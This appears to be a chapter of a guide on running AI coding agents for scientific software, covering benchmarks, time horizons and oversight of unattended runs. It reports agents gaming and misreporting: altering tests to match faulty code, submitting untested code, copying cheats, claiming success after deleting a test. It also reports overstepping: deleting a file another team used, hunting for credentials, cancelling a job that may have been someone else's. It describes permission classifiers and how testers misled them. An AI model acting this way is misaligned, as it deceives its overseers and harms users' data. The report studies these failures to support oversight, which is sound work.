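In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026) studied numerical code directly. Their tasks use the finite element method, which divides an object into small pieces, approximates the behaviour of each with simple formulas, and combines the formulas into one system of equations. The 17 tasks cover topics such as metal that stays bent after the load is removed, the bending of thin plates, and the vibration of blocks. Each task requires one Python function, written to a detailed specification. The researchers compared each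 function's results with those of a reference implementation.

First, 15 models wrote each function five times without running any code. Claude Fable 5.1 did best, with 87.1% of its attempts correct, followed by GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon with 82.4% each. The weakest model managed 32.9%. Difficulty varied widely between tasks. Fourteen models built one type of mesh correctly every time, but only four of the 75 attempts at a particular triangular plate element produced the right formulas.

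In a separate trial, the models wrote tests. A test counted as successful if it accepted the reference implementation and rejected versions with known faults. Astra had the highest success rate at 82.6%, while Fable reached only 49.9%. The much cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna came third at 74.3%, although only 54.1% of the functions it wrote were correct. A research group that chooses a model for its coding ability may therefore get a mediocre tester.

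### Success once and success every time

The researchers then let six of the models run and revise their code, using two harnesses. SimpleAgent could only run Python and submit an answer. OpenHands, a general-purpose harness, could also edit files, browse the web and hand work to other agents.

They measured both Pass@3, the chance that at least one of three attempts is correct, and Pass<sup>3</sup>, the chance that all three are. If an agent succeeds in three of five attempts at a task, any three of those five must include a success, so Pass@3 is 100%. Only one of the ten possible groups of three consists entirely of successes, so Pass<sup>3</sup> is 10%.

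Claude Opus 5 with SimpleAgent had a Pass@3 of 96.5% and a Pass<sup>3</sup> of 77.1%. A scientist with a reliable oracle can benefit from the higher Pass@3 by making several attempts and keeping one that passes. Without one, the scientist can't tell which attempt is right, so the chance of success on a single attempt matters more, and Pass<sup>3</sup> shows how consistent that success is.

Being able to run code helped agents more often than it hurt them. With the SimpleAgent harness, the number of correct attempts rose in 41 of 102 combinations of model and task and fell in 12. With the OpenHands harness, it rose in 31 of 102 and fell in 18. Some of the OpenHands failures came from running out of budget, as more tools gave agents more ways to use it up. Of the 510 OpenHands runs, 83 reached a limit on text or time, compared with nine for SimpleAgent.

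### A separate coder and tester

Hamdi and colleagues also split the work between two agents, much as Anthropic did with its generator and evaluator. The coder wrote the function and could run code at most three times before handing over a version. The tester wrote tests from the task description. It could run the coder's function but not read its source code, so it had less opportunity to adopt the coder's assumptions. It kept its tests from one version to the next and sent back written comments with the names of the failing tests. Only the tester could submit the final version.

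One task involved a rubber-like material that stretches a long way. The coder's first version matched the exact answer for a uniform stretch to about 10<sup>−11</sup>, but when the tester tried other loads and shapes, seven of its 15 tests failed. After one correction, four still failed. The tester then ran a metamorphic test, which needed no reference solution. It moved the whole edge of the object by the same distance, so every interior point should have moved by that distance too, but one did not. This helped the coder find a wrong derivative, and the corrected version passed all 27 of the tester's tests and the researchers' own evaluation.

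The highest Pass<sup>3</sup> in the study was 88.8%, with Astra as coder and Fable as tester. It was 84.7% with the roles reversed. The best single agent, Claude Opus 5 with OpenHands, reached 78.8%.

This comparison does not show that the separate tester caused the improvement. The pair used Fable and Astra, and the researchers did not test either model as a single agent that could run code. Fable already had a Pass<sup>3</sup> of 79.4% without running code. Opus 5 gained 11 points from SimpleAgent alone, so Fable might have matched the pair by using SimpleAgent too. The researchers call the experiment exploratory and recommend comparing pairs with single agents on the same computing budget.

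The results also don't show which model should be the tester. The pair with Fable as tester failed in six of 85 runs and the other pair in ten, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and Astra wrote far better tests in the earlier trial.

### How wrong code passed the agents' own checks

In 249 of the single-agent runs, the agent submitted wrong code. Hamdi and colleagues classified how the agent had checked its work in each of these runs. A run could have several weaknesses, so the counts add up to more than 249.

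| Weakness | Runs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tests covered too few cases | 182 | The agent tested a solver only on a perfect cube, and it failed on distorted shapes |
| Tests checked only general properties | 175 | The agent took the symmetry of a matrix as evidence that its values were right |
| Tests and code shared an error | 71 | Both used the same wrong meaning of a material parameter |
| Agent changed a test or its reading of the result | 30 | It replaced a correct expected stress with one that matched the faulty output |
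| Agent changed the code after testing it | 15 | The new version calculated a negative total for permanent deformation, which is impossible |
| Tests were too lenient to detect an error | 11 | The tolerance was larger than the expected movement, so an answer of zero passed |

The two most common weaknesses were tests changed to fit the code and tests that shared an error with the code. They occurred together in 137 runs. The theory of oracles predicts both, and Baker and colleagues found both in spectroxide.

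In the 15 runs where the agent changed its code after testing, it submitted a version that no test had checked. Fourteen of these runs used SimpleAgent, which accepted a submission if the most recent code execution had ended without an error. It did not compare the submitted code with the code that had been executed. A longer project can easily prevent this by having the harness run the tests on the exact commit it is about to accept.

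These counts have two limits. First, they cover only failed runs, and successful runs may have had equally thin tests but no errors for those tests to miss. Second, language models classified the runs. Three models agreed completely on 104 runs, and a fourth decided the remaining 145.

### Instruction files raise costs more reliably than success

Nearly every project described so far used an instruction file, but experiments have found that these files have little effect on whether agents succeed. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) compared agents with and without an AGENTS.md file, which many coding agents read and which is similar to CLAUDE.md. The experiment used 300 tasks from SWE-bench, a standard collection of real problems in popular Python projects, and 138 tasks from 12 less familiar projects whose developers had already written such files.

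Developer-written files raised the success rate by 2.4% on average and agent-written files lowered it slightly, but neither effect was statistically significant. Agent-written files increased costs by 20% to 23%, and developer-written files increased them by up to 19%.

The agents did follow the instructions. They used the tool uv 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more code, which explains the extra cost. Descriptions of the project's organisation did not help them find the relevant files sooner. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend including only what an agent could not learn from the project itself, such as an unusual convention.

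Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, tested Claude Code and Codex in 288 runs on up to 17 tasks from three projects. Claude passed 53.3% of its runs without an instruction file and 55.6% with one. Codex passed 58.8% without one and 56.9% with one. In the near misses Khatri examined, the agents had enough information but made mistakes in design or detail. The experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect, since Khatri estimates it would have missed even a 30-point improvement more than 40% of the time.

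One project's memory file included a warning that the full test suite took over 20 minutes. Claude ran the full suite an average of 2.4 times per attempt with the file, compared with 3.7 times without it, and finished about 23% sooner. The comparison covers only five tasks, but a similar time saving is plausible for a solver whose full tests take hours.

Adding more kinds of instruction does not reliably help either. In *The Role of Agentic Instruction Categories for Code Generation*, Polandra, Higo and Kula (2026) had agents rebuild five small Python libraries from an instruction file alone, and tested every combination of five kinds of content in that file. About 13% of GPT-5.4's libraries passed all the original tests, and none of the smaller Gemma 4's did. The most useful kind of content differed between the two models.

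Scientists may still need an instruction file, despite the results on ordinary software. In the cosmology project, the file contained the task, so the agent would have had no goal without it. In the experiments by Gloaguen and Khatri, the prompt contained the task and the file only added background. The evidence does suggest keeping such a file short and leaving out general descriptions of the code.

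### When stored notes help

Experiments in which each task fits into one session can't measure the benefit of a progress file. Research on agents' memory comes closer to doing so, but little of it covers projects that last for days.

*PRO-LONG* (2026) reports a test of agents on 25 long games. Some agents could search a complete log of the game, which in one case ran to over 320,000 lines. Others had only their own notes. When the researchers stopped notes from lasting between model calls, agents without the log lost about four points, while those with it were almost unaffected. Notes therefore matter most when no other record exists. A coding project usually has Git, but Git rarely records experiments that the agent abandoned before committing.

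Notes from other tasks help less. *REM* (2026) tested whether giving agents records of earlier work helped them solve 99 coding tasks. Agents with no memory solved 24.9%, while agents with most kinds of record solved 22% to 24%. Complete transcripts of earlier runs also raised the amount of text processed by 41% to 70%. Agents using the paper's own method solved 27.6% and processed less text than agents with no memory. They received a short document at the start and saw the details of a related solution only after a test had failed. The gain is about three tasks, so it may be partly luck, but the reduction in text is a reason to keep progress files brief and put details in separate files.

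A record's connection to the test oracle may matter more than the amount of information it contains. *Push Your Agent* (2026) tested GPT-4.1, a much older model, on 36 tasks with numerical targets. The agent succeeded 44.4% of the time when it remembered which pages of search results it had already seen, and 72.2% when it also had a progress record tied to the program that checked the results. For a solver, the equivalent would be a table of errors that the comparison script fills in, instead of the agent's own account of its progress.

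*Remember When It Matters* (2026) reports that most forms of memory improved an agent's average performance, but one variant, which gave advice without keeping a lasting record, made the agent worse at airline customer service.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with over 20,000 agents, which could see their teammates' submissions. When this record was empty, 33% of agents cheated, compared with 94% of those that saw an accepted cheat. Most agents copied the cheat even when it was labelled as rejected. Cheating also carried over to a new problem with an empty record, where 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen nothing.

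This complicates the advice to record failed attempts. A note that Tsit5 was too slow is harmless because using Tsit5 isn't cheating. But a note that a factor of 0.27 made every test pass could lead an agent in a later session to try something similar, even if it is recorded as a mistake. Vaid's agents saw teammates' submissions, which may influence an agent more than a brief note in a progress file. Until someone tests whether such notes encourage cheating, it seems safer to record the fault that the trick concealed and leave out the trick.

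### Cheating rates differ widely between models

The choice of model may matter as much as anything in the harness. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published the rates at which 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks. Its test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). The figures below for the Claude models, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), and the rest come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*.

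| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The highest rate is nearly 80 times the lowest, and the rates for Google's models alone differ by a factor of eight. Gray Swan counts more than test gaming as cheating. In one example from Faisal, an agent that had to free up disk space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

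A low cheating rate per task can still add up over a long project. In a project of 50 independent tasks like these, a model with a 4.1% rate would have about an 88% chance of cheating at least once, and a model with a 0.8% rate would have about a 33% chance. Real tasks are not independent, but the calculation shows why even the better models need checks.

Hard tasks may also bring out more cheating. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks with tempting shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step. Models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks did so more often on harder versions. An agent that has spent all night trying to reduce an error from 1% to 0.1% is in a similar position. According to the paper's summary, simple changes to the test environment reduced cheating by 88% without making the models less successful, so scientists don't have to rely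 on the model's honesty alone.

### Passing tests and satisfying an expert

Code can also pass its tests without any cheating and still be something that an expert would reject. In a 2025 study of SWE-bench by Wang, Pradel and Liu, 29.6% of the patches that passed the available tests behaved differently from the developers' own solution, as Ma and colleagues report.

Experts would not necessarily turn down the same share of patches, because some of the differences may be harmless and experts might reject other patches that are hard to read or maintain. For scientific code, they also have to judge whether the equations are right, which is how physicists caught the electron cooling error in spectroxide.

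### What short experiments leave out

Controlled experiments can separate causes that a single project mixes together. For example, the runs without tests were needed to tell whether access to the tests led agents to bypass the library. Repeated runs also show how much results vary by chance. Two of GPT's three warned runs ended with the library bypassed and the third with a genuine but incomplete library, so a developer who saw only one run could have drawn the wrong conclusion.

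The drawback is that the tasks are short. The longest Claude run in *Building to the Test* took under four hours, and Hamdi and colleagues stopped every agent after two. These runs were too short for a stall as long as the one in CLAX-PT to develop. Most of the tasks also came from ordinary software. The finite element study is the main exception, but its tasks were single functions with complete specifications, not a program whose coupled stages can hide one another's errors.

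Records of everyday use show what agents do in practice, but they can't separate the effects of task, model and instructions as a controlled experiment can, because users chose all three. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe misreporting of success in about 2%. In one of these, the agent said it had converted a set of tests after deleting one that it could not convert.

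An experiment that combined both would repeat a whole scientific project with and without an aid such as a progress file. At the list price of the NICAM port, five runs of each kind would cost about $56,000 in model use. Finding supervisors would be harder. The port took 797 instructions from its developers, and every repeat would need people who had not already learned from the previous one where the errors were.

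## Measured success rates on long tasks

Nobody has measured how often agents succeed at a whole scientific project, because repeating one is too expensive. Evaluators have instead measured success on smaller tasks, the longest of which would take a person about a week or somewhat more. These rates are useful for planning a project that lasts several days only if its parts resemble those tasks.

### Measuring length in human hours

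METR's time horizon measures task length by the hours a skilled person would need, because an agent's running time is a poor guide to difficulty. A long run may only mean that the agent is stuck, as happened in CLAX-PT. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

To find the length of a task, METR usually pays software engineers, machine learning specialists and security experts to attempt it. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives very slow attempts less weight than an ordinary average would. Agents then attempt the same task six times, and a program scores the results.

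METR fits each model's results with an S-shaped curve that falls from near-certain success on the shortest tasks to near-certain failure on the longest. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50% success. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks.

The people METR pays are new to each task, so a two-hour task is one that a new employee or a freelancer could finish in two hours. Someone who already knows the project might need much less time. A scientist using these figures should therefore estimate how long the work would take a competent newcomer, not the colleague who wrote the existing code.

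The hours also have to belong to one connected piece of work. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Converting a hundred unrelated subroutines is therefore mostly a collection of short tasks, while debugging a coupled solver is a long one because each fix depends on what the earlier ones revealed.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Difficulty hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, but it rose steadily after that. The increase in difficulty from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much smaller than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases in length.

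### Horizons at 50% and 80%

A 50% success rate is a low standard for code that nobody will read closely. METR also reports an 80% horizon from the same curve. The table gives both horizons with 95% confidence intervals. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* took these figures from METR's data in October 2026.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
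| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |

The 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 was more than twice that of Opus 4.5, but its 80% horizon was only 21 minutes longer, a difference well within the uncertainty. The model behind the cosmology solver could sometimes finish very long tasks, but it failed one time in five on tasks of little more than an hour.

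METR does not publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could ruin the result. If a scoring error made 2% of the tasks impossible, no model could reach 99% at any length. Extending the curve for Opus 4.6 to 99% gives a horizon of about 20 seconds, which is too far from most of the data to mean much.

Newer models do considerably better. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) describes the update Kinniment and colleagues published in November. Citing The Information, Faisal writes that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of task the best models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

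Estimates for tasks this long are much less certain than those for short tasks. The suite behind the table has 228 tasks (METR, 2026). Only 31 take eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those and estimated the rest. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite, which is one reason for adding longer tasks in November.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how much the results depend on errors in METR's figures for how long tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons were less stable. If the human times were all too long or too short by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3, so a 12-hour horizon could be about 5 to 28 hours. METR also leaves out people who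 failed a task, and counting them raised the horizons by 28–47%. The evidence that agents are improving quickly is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular horizon.

### How errors accumulate

A long project can fail even if the agent rarely makes a mistake. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and its mistakes are independent, the chance that it gets all 100 steps of a project right is 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37%.

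If tests catch nine errors in ten and the agent repairs them, only one step in a thousand leaves an error behind, and the chance of a correct program rises to 0.999<sup>100</sup>, or about 90%. With the same tests, the agent could take 1,000 steps before the chance fell back to 37%. This is the main reason projects lasting several days are possible with models that make mistakes every hour.

The calculation assumes that the tests are equally likely to catch every error. In practice, they catch some kinds almost always and others never. For instance, spectroxide's 375 tests would not have caught its bremsstrahlung error, however often the agent ran them. The table shows what happens if the tests cannot detect one error in five.

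| Checks | All correct after 100 steps | All correct after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0.004% |
| Repair nine errors in ten | 90% | 37% |
| Miss one error in five entirely, repair nine in ten of the rest | 76% | 6% |
| Miss one error in five entirely, repair all the rest | 82% | 14% |

Perfecting the existing tests raises the chance of success after 100 steps only from 76% to 82%. To raise it further, the group needs a different kind of test, such as a comparison with published values.

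A scientist also can't work out the catch rate from the project's records, because they list only the errors that somebody found. Planting faults gives an estimate, but only for the kinds of fault that someone thought to plant. An agent may also respond to a caught error without fixing its cause. When the tests caught an error in CLAX-PT, the agent's first response was to multiply by 0.27.

METR's results show another weakness in the calculation. If every hour of work carried the same risk of failure, a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would have an 80% horizon of 3.9 hours, because 0.5<sup>3.9/12</sup> is about 0.8. The measured 80% horizon for Opus 4.6 is 70 minutes. The model fails more often on short tasks, and less often on very long ones, than it would if the risk were constant.

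A likely reason is that some tasks suit a model and others don't, whatever their length. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A Ralph loop, which keeps sending the agent back to the task, may help with the mixed group. On tasks the agent always fails, the loop mainly adds cost, and the agent needs a hint, a different harness or a better model.

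### Long tasks with a complete specification

The fitted curve for Opus 4.6 implies a success rate of about 10% on a task that would take a person 500 hours, or roughly three months. Yet Cotra pointed out in March 2026 that agents had already written a browser and a C compiler, and ported a large game, each of which would take people weeks or months. The results were imperfect, but better than one would expect from the measured horizons.

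These projects had unusually complete specifications, and many of their parts could be tested separately. METR avoids tasks that divide easily into independent pieces, so its time-horizon estimates may well be too low for this kind of work. But a few successes don't prove this, because failed attempts rarely become public.

Of 19 METR software engineering tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least once but only four reliably.

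### Success rates inside OpenAI

METR's tasks are self-contained, and a computer can score them. OpenAI has published figures for the research tasks that its own staff give to agents, which are closer to ordinary work. Its October estimate is that agents finished, without help, 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

Success rates varied widely around the average, depending on the task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring a model's training, but at only 25% of those that involved writing inference code, which runs a finished model for its users. Inference code has to be fast and fit into a large existing system, so it probably has more in common with a production climate model than monitoring does. A scientist planning to have an agent write a solver should expect a success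 rate closer to 25% than to the average, at least without a reference implementation.

The set of tasks can also change over time. Researchers may hand over harder work as they come to trust the agents, which would hide some of the improvement. They may also learn which tasks to keep for themselves, which would exaggerate the improvement.

The best public models now succeed about half the time on METR tasks that represent a week's work. Agents inside OpenAI reach about the same rate on work of two to four hours. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the two kinds of measurement by the length of task that models complete 80% of the time. The lengths on METR's scale, estimated from the models' general benchmark scores, were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Naam concludes that real work is far messier than the benchmarks.

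Part of the gap may arise because METR times newcomers, while OpenAI's estimates presumably describe people who know the company's code. Someone who knows the code gets much more done in three hours. Naam also compares an extrapolation with a measurement. But a ratio of 33 is hard to explain by timing alone, and METR's own work is consistent with Naam's conclusion. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that success rates dropped substantially when researchers judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scores.

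*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a similar result from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. Epoch gave six models real tasks from its own work. None of them, including the two models with the highest scores on Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

### When no test can settle the matter

Models remain weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding. They designed evaluations that METR's staff did not find useful, and they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America.

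Outsiders often can't check what research agents have done. Ding and colleagues examined 24 automated research systems and found that 83% had released code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run.

A task can be hard even when its test is precise. In the NanoGPT speedrun, people compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard in the shortest time, so any claimed improvement can be checked by timing a run. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how 82 successive improvements made the training 33 times as fast. METR then had six models continue from a version that people had already heavily optimised, with a budget of up to $10,000 per attempt, and the models made only small contributions.

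METR estimated that people needed roughly 16 hours of work for each 1% of speedup, or about $2,500, though it considers this figure very uncertain. Two of the most active contributors said they spent most of their time on ideas that did not work. The last stage of developing a numerical solver may be similar. Once the obvious mistakes are fixed, most attempts to reduce the error from 1% to 0.1% may also fail, and the test would show only that they failed.

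### Estimating the odds for a solver

None of these measurements used a multi-day project in computational science. METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR found that time horizons grew similarly in other fields, but their lengths differed widely. The finite element study is closer to scientific computing, but each task required only a single function. OpenAI's figures cover messier work, though only at one company and in one field.

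METR also has people review suspicious runs and correct the score if the agent cheated. A research group that relies on its own test suite would count those runs as successes. If the model cheats often, the group's apparent success rate could be well above the real one.

The rates are most useful for estimating how much help an agent will need. Suppose a solver divides into 50 pieces that would each take a competent newcomer about 70 minutes. Opus 4.6 has an 80% success rate on tasks of that length, so it would get about ten pieces wrong on the first attempt. If the agent can identify those pieces by comparing its results with a reference implementation, it can try them again, and a person has to deal only with the ones it keeps getting wrong.

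Without an effective check such as a reference, the chance that all 50 pieces are right would be about one in 70,000. A much better model that gets each piece right 98% of the time would still produce a correct solver only 36% of the time. In a project this long, the quality of the checks matters more than the difference between two good models.

A group can also measure the success rate on its own code before a long run. It could give the agent ten typical routines from the old program and compare the new versions with the originals on inputs the agent has not seen. Ten routines are enough to reveal a serious problem, because an agent with a true success rate of 98% would almost never fail at three of them. But if the agent gets nine right, its true rate could still be anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%, so a test this small can't show that it is reliable.

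## Oversight of unattended runs: permissions, records and incidents

Success rates describe only the finished code. To produce it, an agent runs thousands of commands on a real machine, and some can do damage that no test will reveal or repair. The agent might delete a colleague's data, cancel the wrong job or send unpublished results to an outside server.

An agent that asks before each command lets a person block harmful ones, but it can't work overnight because it stops at the first question until somebody answers. An agent that never asks can keep working, but it may run a harmful command that nobody has checked. Developers now try to avoid this choice by limiting what the agent can access and having a second model approve its riskier commands.

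### Why people are poor at approving commands

OpenAI's Codex normally works in a sandbox and asks for approval to act outside it, for instance to use the network. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, of which 720 needed approval. At one action every 20 seconds, an agent would ask for approval about every five minutes.

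People soon stop reading permission requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of them, although they reject 39% of the plans that Claude proposes. By June 2026, nearly half of the active users of the command-line version had also written a rule that let some commands run without approval. Many of these rules covered any program in a language such as Python, which in practice permits almost anything.

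Anthropic also paid for an experiment with 1,053 professional testers. Partway through a coding session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The testers worked on a project set up for the study, so they had less to lose than a scientist with irreplaceable data. Anthropic also has an interest in the automated check. The decline within sessions is harder to dismiss because the stakes stayed the same throughout.

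### Approval by a second model

Auto mode, the default in Claude Code since August 2026, lets the agent read files and edit the project directory freely. Most other actions go to a classifier, a model that decides whether to allow or block them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that a fast first stage flags doubtful actions and a slower second stage reasons about those. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to a bad decision. That would be a danger with an agent that defends its mistakes, as Claude did in the spectroxide project.

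In tests of an early version, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. It also let through 17% of 52 real actions by agents that went beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a request to clean up a proposed change does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history.

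Anthropic later compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because different people chose the two modes for different work.

OpenAI's version, Auto-review, has a separate agent judge each request to leave the sandbox. In the sample of 10,000 actions, it approved 713 of the 720 requests. The working agent found another way to proceed after four of the seven refusals and stopped to ask a person after the other three. At one action every 20 seconds, a person would be interrupted about once every 18 hours, which makes an overnight run practical.

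Trębacz and colleagues report that Auto-review caught 90.3% of constructed cases in which an agent overreached, but they warn against treating it as a guarantee. Testers found ways to mislead it. It also does not check what the agent does inside the sandbox, so it offers little protection against a model that hides its intentions.

Automated approval can still stall an unattended run. According to Anthropic's documentation, auto mode pauses after it blocks three actions in a row or 20 in total, and the agent goes back to asking for permission. If it is running in a tmux terminal, it then waits for the scientist to respond. At the early version's false-alarm rate, harmless actions alone would trigger 20 blocks after about 5,000 actions, or 28 hours at one action every 20 seconds. A non-interactive run continues without the blocked action, so it may finish with something missing.

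A scientist can also set limits in conversation, such as "don't touch the shared data". The classifier applies them, but it rereads them from the conversation each time, so a limit can be lost when compaction removes the message. Compaction does not remove a deny rule in the settings file.

Neither company's system checks whether the science is correct. An agent can replace a correct expected value or add a factor of 0.27 with an ordinary edit inside the project directory, and auto mode approves such edits without consulting the classifier.

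### Containers, networks and credentials

Isolation limits what a command can affect once it has been approved to run. Claude Code's built-in sandbox restricts shell commands but not the agent's file-editing tools, so Anthropic says in its documentation that the sandbox is insufficient on its own for fully unattended runs. A container or a virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system) can enclose the whole agent, and Anthropic advises always using this kind of isolation when permission prompts are switched off.

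Carlini followed that practice for the compiler. One agent accidentally shut down every Bash process it could reach, including the loop that was running it. On a scientist's ordinary account, the same mistake could also have ended other work.

An agent running in a container can still change any directory it has permission to write to, and if it has network access, it can leak any data it can read. It might also alter its own settings so that a program runs outside the container the next time someone starts Claude Code. For this reason, Anthropic recommends reviewing the writable directories after an unattended run.

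Restricting an agent's network access reduces the risk of leaks and limits exposure to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or file for the agent to follow. Codex has no network access by default, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. For its own staff, OpenAI allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. A solver project might need access only to the model provider, the Git server and a source of software packages.

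An agent that runs under a scientist's account normally has all the scientist's permissions. In one incident at Anthropic, an agent encountered a login error and began searching the machine for other credentials, such as access keys, without asking. The surest protection is to keep unneeded credentials out of the agent's reach. Anthropic's hosted agent service connects the code repository before the agent starts, so the agent can push commits without having the access key.

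Clusters make oversight harder. The Kempner Institute's *Using Agentic AI on the Cluster* explains that Claude Code saves its login in the user's home directory, where it works on every machine in the cluster and in batch jobs. This lets a run restart without a person's help, but the agent can probably read the saved credential.

Spending limits are useful but approximate. LinuxJedi, a developer's blog, describes a test in which Claude Code had a limit of one cent and stopped after spending about eight. Apparently it checks the total only after a response is complete. An overrun of a few cents hardly matters on a budget of $200. A larger gap is that the limit covers only model usage. Any jobs the agent submits use the group's computing allocation, and they can keep running after the agent's own job has reached its 48-hour limit.

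### What supercomputing centres require

Computing centres have begun to publish rules that hold users responsible for what their agents do. Purdue RCAC's *Acceptable Use & Etiquette* makes users as accountable for an agent's commands as if they had typed them, even though an agent can issue commands faster than anyone can read them. LUMI's *AI agent guide*, a draft for users of a European supercomputer, takes the same position. NCAR's *Using Agentic Coding Assistants*, from the US atmospheric research centre, adds that an agent does not know the centre's policy unless the user explains it. The relevant rules therefore belong in the instruction file.

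Many of the rules protect login nodes, the shared machines where users edit files and submit jobs. Clemson University bans agents from them, and Stanford advises against using agents there. MIT CSAIL's *Agentic Coding Best Practices* warns that a script kills any agents it finds on the login servers. CHTC, at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, lets agents help prepare and troubleshoot jobs on its equivalent machines, but not run the scientific calculations there. Clemson also forbids rapid loops of scheduler commands, which an agent could easily create by checking every second whether a job has finished.

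Mishra-Sharma's set-up complies with the rules about login nodes because the agent runs inside a scheduled job on another machine. Supervision rules are a bigger obstacle. NERSC, a US national supercomputing centre, says its goal is not to let a model operate unsupervised. NCAR tells users of shared systems not to turn on modes that run commands without asking. FASRC, which runs research clusters at Harvard, wants users to monitor their sessions actively and use a sandbox or container where possible.

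A 48-hour run that a scientist checks by phone would break NCAR's rule and might not count as active monitoring at Harvard. Clemson permits "bounded non-interactive tasks", but its examples are summarising logs and reviewing code. Anyone planning a run of several days on a shared cluster should therefore ask the centre first.

Manual approval may protect a cluster less than its managers expect, because the testers approved so many dangerous commands. It does keep a person at the keyboard who can stop an agent that is overloading the file system. USC CARC's *AI Coding Agents* describes another approach, a safety layer that the centre's staff built around Claude Code and Codex. They note that one wrong command could delete the wrong directory or slow down a login node for hundreds of people. A centre-run layer does not depend on every user choosing good settings.

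Some of auto mode's default rules address the same problems. It blocks commands that would affect anything beyond the job or resource the user named, such as other people's jobs. In Anthropic's example, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, although it could have belonged to someone else.

### What a person can see from a distance

A scientist who checks in twice a day usually looks at the commits, the test results and the progress file. The agent writes much of this material, so an agent that is mistaken about its work can produce a reassuring record without intending to mislead.

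| Record | Who produces it | What it can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | Git records the changes, and the agent writes the messages | Attempts the agent abandoned, and actions outside the repository |
| Progress file | The agent | Anything the agent overlooked or misunderstood |
| Test results copied into the progress file | The agent | Whether the agent changed the tests, or changed the code afterwards |
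| Test results from a separate machine | The test program | Faults that the tests cannot detect |
| Scheduler records | The scheduler | Why the agent submitted a job |
| Session transcript | The harness records commands and output, and the agent writes the explanations | Little from the session, but it is too long to read in full |

A commit does not show how many attempts came before it. If a commit message reads "Error now below 0.1%", the agent may have corrected a wrong equation, or it may have tried a hundred constants until one passed. Either change might be a single line. Only the transcript would show the repeated attempts, which are the best sign that the agent tuned a constant.

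A log can also look normal when the work is making no progress, as happened in CLAX-PT before Nguyen adopted the rule about when to call a human.

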